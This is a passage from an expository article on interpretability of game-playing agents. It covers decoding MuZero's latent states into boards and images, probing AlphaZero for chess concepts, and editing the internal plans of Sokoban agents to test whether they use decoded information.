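A decoded picture explains an agent's move only if three conditions hold. The information must be *recoverable*, meaning a decoder can compute it from the latent state. The picture must be *faithful*, showing what the state contains and not something the decoder filled in. And the agent must *use* the information, so that changing it in the state would change the agent's predictions or moves.

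Suppose the latent state in the corridor consists of two numbers, one for the cell and one for the lamp, and the prediction function uses only the first. A decoder can draw the lamp correctly every time, but the agent doesn't use this information. Changing the second number from 1 to 0 puts out the lamp in the decoded picture and leaves every reward, value and policy the same.

A more misleading state would store the cell number twice, with the decoder reading the first copy and the prediction function reading the second. While the copies agree, the picture seems to explain every move. If an error in the dynamics function turns (3, 3) into (3, 4), the picture still shows cell 3, but the value is now 1, the value for cell 4. Training penalises errors in the picture and the value, but it doesn't require the decoder and the prediction function to read the same numbers.

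### A search tree turned back into boards

The best case for decoding is a Gomoku search tree published by Guei and colleagues. Each of its ten nodes shows the real board after the moves so far beside the board decoded from the latent state, along with the policy and value.

Five of the nodes are positions that could occur in a game, and the decoder drew all five accurately. The other five are impossible, and its images of them were blurry. In one, a player had put a stone on an occupied point. The other four continued the game after Black had already won. A person can therefore quickly see where the search has reached positions that couldn't occur in a real game.

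In board games, much of what a decoder shows can be worked out without one, because every branch of the search tree is labelled with a move and anyone who knows the rules can play through the moves to find the position. The decoder is still useful for checking the model, since a match between the decoded board and the actual position is evidence that the latent state still follows the game. In Atari, a person can't work out the next screen from the moves alone, so decoded images would be more useful there, but they are also much worse than decoded boards.

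### How good the pictures are

Guei and colleagues compared decoded and real observations in five games. The table covers positions from late in training, which are the most familiar to the finished agent.

| Game | Decoded from encoded states | Decoded from unrolled states |
|---|---|---|
| Go | accurate stones | clear at first, blurry after 20 steps |
| Gomoku | mostly accurate, with a few blurry stones that don't exist | clear at first, blurry after 20 steps |
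| Breakout | most outlines correct, but no ball | paddle, bricks and score can blur |
| Ms. Pac-Man | no moving object is clear | Pac-Man, ghosts and score can blur |
| Pong | ball visible but blurry | ball and score can blur |

They attribute the difference between board games and Atari to the visual complexity of the observations. A Go observation consists of 1,458 zeros and ones, while an Atari image has 27,648 colour values. They suggest that the results were worse for Gomoku than for Go because the Gomoku board is larger, with 225 points instead of 81.

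The two loss weights also matter much more in Atari than in Go. In Go, the pictures were clear at every setting, except that some stones were misplaced when the decoder weight was below 1. This happened in a *ko*, a position where the players could keep recapturing single stones. Adding a consistency loss made almost no difference. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at decoder weights of 1 and 15 and much better at 25 and 35, and the consistency loss made them much clearer.

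An agent can play well from latent states that decode badly. Even with a weight of 25 and a consistency loss, the ball was missing from the decoded Breakout frames, yet this agent averaged 359 points. It could hardly have done that without some information about where the ball was going. The latent state probably contains that information in a form the decoder didn't learn to draw, since a few missing pixels add little to its loss.

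A probe trained to predict the ball's coordinates avoids this problem, because the ball's size on the screen doesn't affect the probe's loss. Zhang used such probes on IRIS, one of the two Breakout simulators mentioned earlier. Linear probes recovered much of the ball's position, explaining 85% of the variance in its horizontal position and 58% in its vertical position, though they explained more than 99.9% for the paddle and the score. Applying the same kind of probe to MuZero's latent state could show whether the ball is missing from that state or only from the picture.

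### Blur as a warning sign

Guei and colleagues suggest using decoded pictures to find the kinds of latent states that are unfamiliar to MuZero. Researchers could then design attacks that steer the agent into such situations and expose its weaknesses. The impossible Gomoku positions support this idea, as do the unfamiliar positions from early in training. The early positions decoded worse than recent ones in all five games, with bricks missing in Breakout and false stones in the board games.

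Blur would be easy to measure in board games. Real positions are encoded using only zeros and ones, so a decoded value of 0.5 suggests a problem even if nobody knows the true position.

But blur has other causes. A deterministic model draws a half-lit lamp when the lamp is random, however familiar the corridor is. The decoder itself may also be poor. *LePlanner* (2026), which trains a controller to plan through a frozen LeWorldModel, uses a simple control for this. It compares three images for each moment:

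1. the real observation;
2. the image decoded from the encoded state;
3. the image decoded from the predicted state.

If the second image is already blurry, the decoder or the encoder is at fault, and blur in the third is weak evidence about the model's predictions. The second image was blurry on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block. In TwoRoom, where the agent walks through a doorway, the second image matched the first almost perfectly. The third was also clear, so checking only for blur would have missed its error. It showed the agent stuck against the wall while the real agent went through the door.

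Blur is also weak evidence of whether a value is correct. In one of the impossible Gomoku positions, White completes five in a row after Black has won. The picture is blurry, but the value correctly favours Black. Blur could still help researchers decide which states to examine first.

### What a decoder can add or change

A decoder can fill in typical details that the latent state doesn't contain. Suppose the corridor's lamp is on 90% of the time, but the state doesn't encode whether it is on. A decoder trained on squared error will then draw the lamp at 90% brightness in every picture. A viewer who concludes that the lamp is on will usually be right, even though the state doesn't contain that information.

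Powerful decoders make this problem harder to detect, because they can compute facts that the agent did not. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that an encrypted image contains as much information as the original. How much a reader can extract from it depends on how much computation the reader can do. The same applies to a latent state, so a recovered fact may come as much from the decoder's computation as from the agent's.

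One test is to compare the decoder with a baseline that outputs the average image for every state. The baseline's error was 324 times that of *LePlanner*'s decoder in TwoRoom, but only 3.7 times on new PushT images. A low average error can still hide a small detail that the decoder invented, so researchers should also test exceptions, such as corridors where the lamp is off.

Another objection is that Guei and colleagues train the decoder jointly with the agent, so the decoder shapes the latent states. Its pictures therefore show the latent states of a different agent from ordinary MuZero. The two agents play about equally well but may represent the game differently. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to understand an existing agent, but it matters less to someone building a new one, who can use the version with the decoder.

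A post-hoc decoder leaves the agent unchanged. Maes and colleagues used one to recover whole scenes from LeWorldModel, although the model was trained without a reconstruction loss. However, such a decoder can fail for reasons that are hard to identify. For example, the one Ye and colleagues used failed on unrolled states, which make up almost the whole search tree, when the agent had no consistency loss. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a consistency loss can make the search easier to interpret because it keeps unrolled states close to encoded ones, but adding that loss also changes the agent.

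Accurate decoded images don't guarantee good planning either. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested a version of LeWorldModel that plans at two levels. The model's predicted states decoded into images that closely matched the real ones, with a structural similarity of 0.98 out of 1, so a loss of visual information probably doesn't explain its control failures. Maes and colleagues likewise found a gap in planning performance that less informative states did not explain. *PhyLatent* (2026) concludes that how well a state decodes and how well it supports planning are "related but not identical properties".

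The most basic objection is that decoding a state correctly doesn't explain the value the network assigns to it. AlphaZero searches with a perfect simulator, so every node in its tree is already an exact board position, yet its planning isn't transparent. A person who sees a board next to a value of 0.8 still doesn't know which features of the position led to that number, or why the policy prior left another move almost unexplored.

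### Probing AlphaZero for human concepts

McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as one that returns 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took many concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 more. For each concept, they trained linear probes on every layer of the network at many stages of the network's training, using positions from human games.

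A probe halfway through the network could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an *r*² above 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. This suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. If MuZero's networks do the same, a decoded search tree would miss some of its planning.

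Concepts can also help explain value estimates, which pictures can't. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value estimates from a weighted sum of concepts. Early in training, the number and type of pieces mattered most, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

This approach depends on having the right list of concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network and had four leading grandmasters study them.

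Probes also don't show whether the network uses a concept, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tried to address this in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Besides probing the network, they gave AlphaZero positions it could win only by playing the moves a concept calls for. By the end of training, it could win with all the connecting patterns they tested. But they didn't check whether a mistake in representing a pattern leads to a mistake in play, so AlphaZero might have found the winning moves in some other way.

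### Editing the plan of a Sokoban agent

A more direct test is to edit the information inside the agent and see how the agent's behavior changes. Two groups of researchers did this with DRCs, recurrent networks that play Sokoban and carry an internal state from one step to the next. DRCs have no separate world model or tree search, but they play better when given extra time to compute before moving.

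In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes on an agent's internal state. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. Together, these predictions formed a map of the agent's plan. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the internal state at squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route.

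Edits to the agent's own route worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Edits to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors. The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, so such experiments need a control.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on standard difficult levels. They made the smallest change to the internal state *s* that would raise a probe's score to a chosen level α:

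$$s' = s + \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - w\cdot s)$$

Here *w* contains the probe's weights. If *s* = (1, 2), *w* = (0, 2) and α = 10, the edit changes the state to (1, 5), which raises the score from 4 to 10. The first number in the state stays the same because its weight is 0.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1 score, out of 100) | Edits that changed the agent's actions as intended |
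|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The next box is the clearest real example of information that researchers can recover but that the agent may not use. Its probe was slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction and nearly as accurate as the one for box directions, yet editing the next-box information almost never had the intended effect. Probe accuracy alone would have suggested that all three were part of the plan.

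A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the plan only at the current square, so the rest of the internal state could still contradict the edit. This may be why changing the agent's direction rarely worked for them but nearly always worked for Bush and colleagues, who edited several squares at once on simple levels with a second route available. The agent also resisted pushes that would have left a box stuck. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that avoided an obvious dead end, the success rate for changing box directions rose to 82.5%.

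Edits can also have unintended effects. McGrath and colleagues warn that changing a network's internal state may put the network in a condition that never occurs in practice, so that its later computations stop making sense. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit should change the intended information without corrupting the rest of the state.

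### Has anyone done this to MuZero?

No published study seems to have edited MuZero's latent states to test whether a fact decoded from them affects its moves. The most similar experiments use other world models.

The further Zhang shifted IRIS's internal states along a probe's direction, the more the model's predictions changed. This may mean that the model uses the information the probe decodes, but a large enough push in almost any direction might have a similar effect, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured changes in the predicted screen, not in a planner's choices.

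MuZero's dynamics function transforms an edited state again at every further step of the search. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked an edit through repeated transformations of this kind in a recurrent world model of two moving objects. They changed an object's velocity by moving the model's 192-number state along four directions, then ran the model for 12 steps without new observations. After one step, only 1% to 14% of the edit's effect on the state, measured by squared size, still lay along the original four directions. Between 87% and 97% lay along the directions into which the model's own dynamics had carried them. A probe direction that works at the root of MuZero's tree may therefore be the wrong one to edit a few steps deeper.

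A state can also record the present correctly while the model gets the effects of actions wrong. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared the effects of the same actions in the real environment and in the model. On a task with a running robot, probes could read the robot's speed from three LeWorldModel agents. But the agents' predictions of how actions would affect speed five steps later were less accurate than predicting no effect. Another type of model did not fail this severely on the same task, and on a second task only one of three LeWorldModel agents did.

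Vakalis also tested TD-MPC2, which is closer to MuZero because it learns from rewards and values. Among five published versions of different sizes, those that predicted the robot's movements less accurately earned less reward, although all five predicted reward about equally well. In a test of three other TD-MPC2 agents, the probes were too inaccurate to show whether the models predicted the effects of actions correctly.

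### What decoding costs, and how to test a decoded plan

Decoding latent states is easier in board games than in Atari. In board games, Guei and colleagues needed only a decoder weight of 1 and no consistency loss, and the agents played about as well as they did without a decoder. In Atari, they needed a much higher weight, a consistency loss and gradient clipping, and the decoded images still left out the ball. The decoder also adds computation during training, and during search if someone wants to view the states in the tree.

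Decoded boards take much longer to read than to produce. A Gomoku game of 30 moves with 400 simulations per move produces about 12,000 of them, so somebody has to choose which ones to look at. MuZero's move also depends on the visit counts from the whole search, not on any single branch. For now, decoding is more useful for finding errors in the model than for explaining why the agent chose a move.

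To test whether an agent acts on the decoded plan, researchers could start with the trained models that Guei and colleagues published. In a Gomoku search, they could pick a node where Black has four stones in a row and can complete the five at only one point. They would then change the latent state as little as possible until the decoder showed one of White's distant stones moved to that point, with the rest of the board unchanged.

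If the search relies on what the picture shows, the edited state's value should move close to the value the network gives when it encodes the real blocked position. Continuing the search from the edited state should shift visits to other branches and, in positions where Black's attack was decisive, change the move. Random edits of the same size and edits that only move an irrelevant stone should have much less effect.

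If the picture changes but the value and the move don't, the edit may not have changed the information the agent uses. To check this, the researchers could encode the real positions before and after the stone moves, and add the difference between their latent states to the node's latent state. If this edit changes the agent's move but not the picture, the decoder and the search use different parts of the state, as in the corridor with two copies of the cell number. In Breakout, the researchers would need a probe to edit the ball's position, because the decoder doesn't draw the ball.
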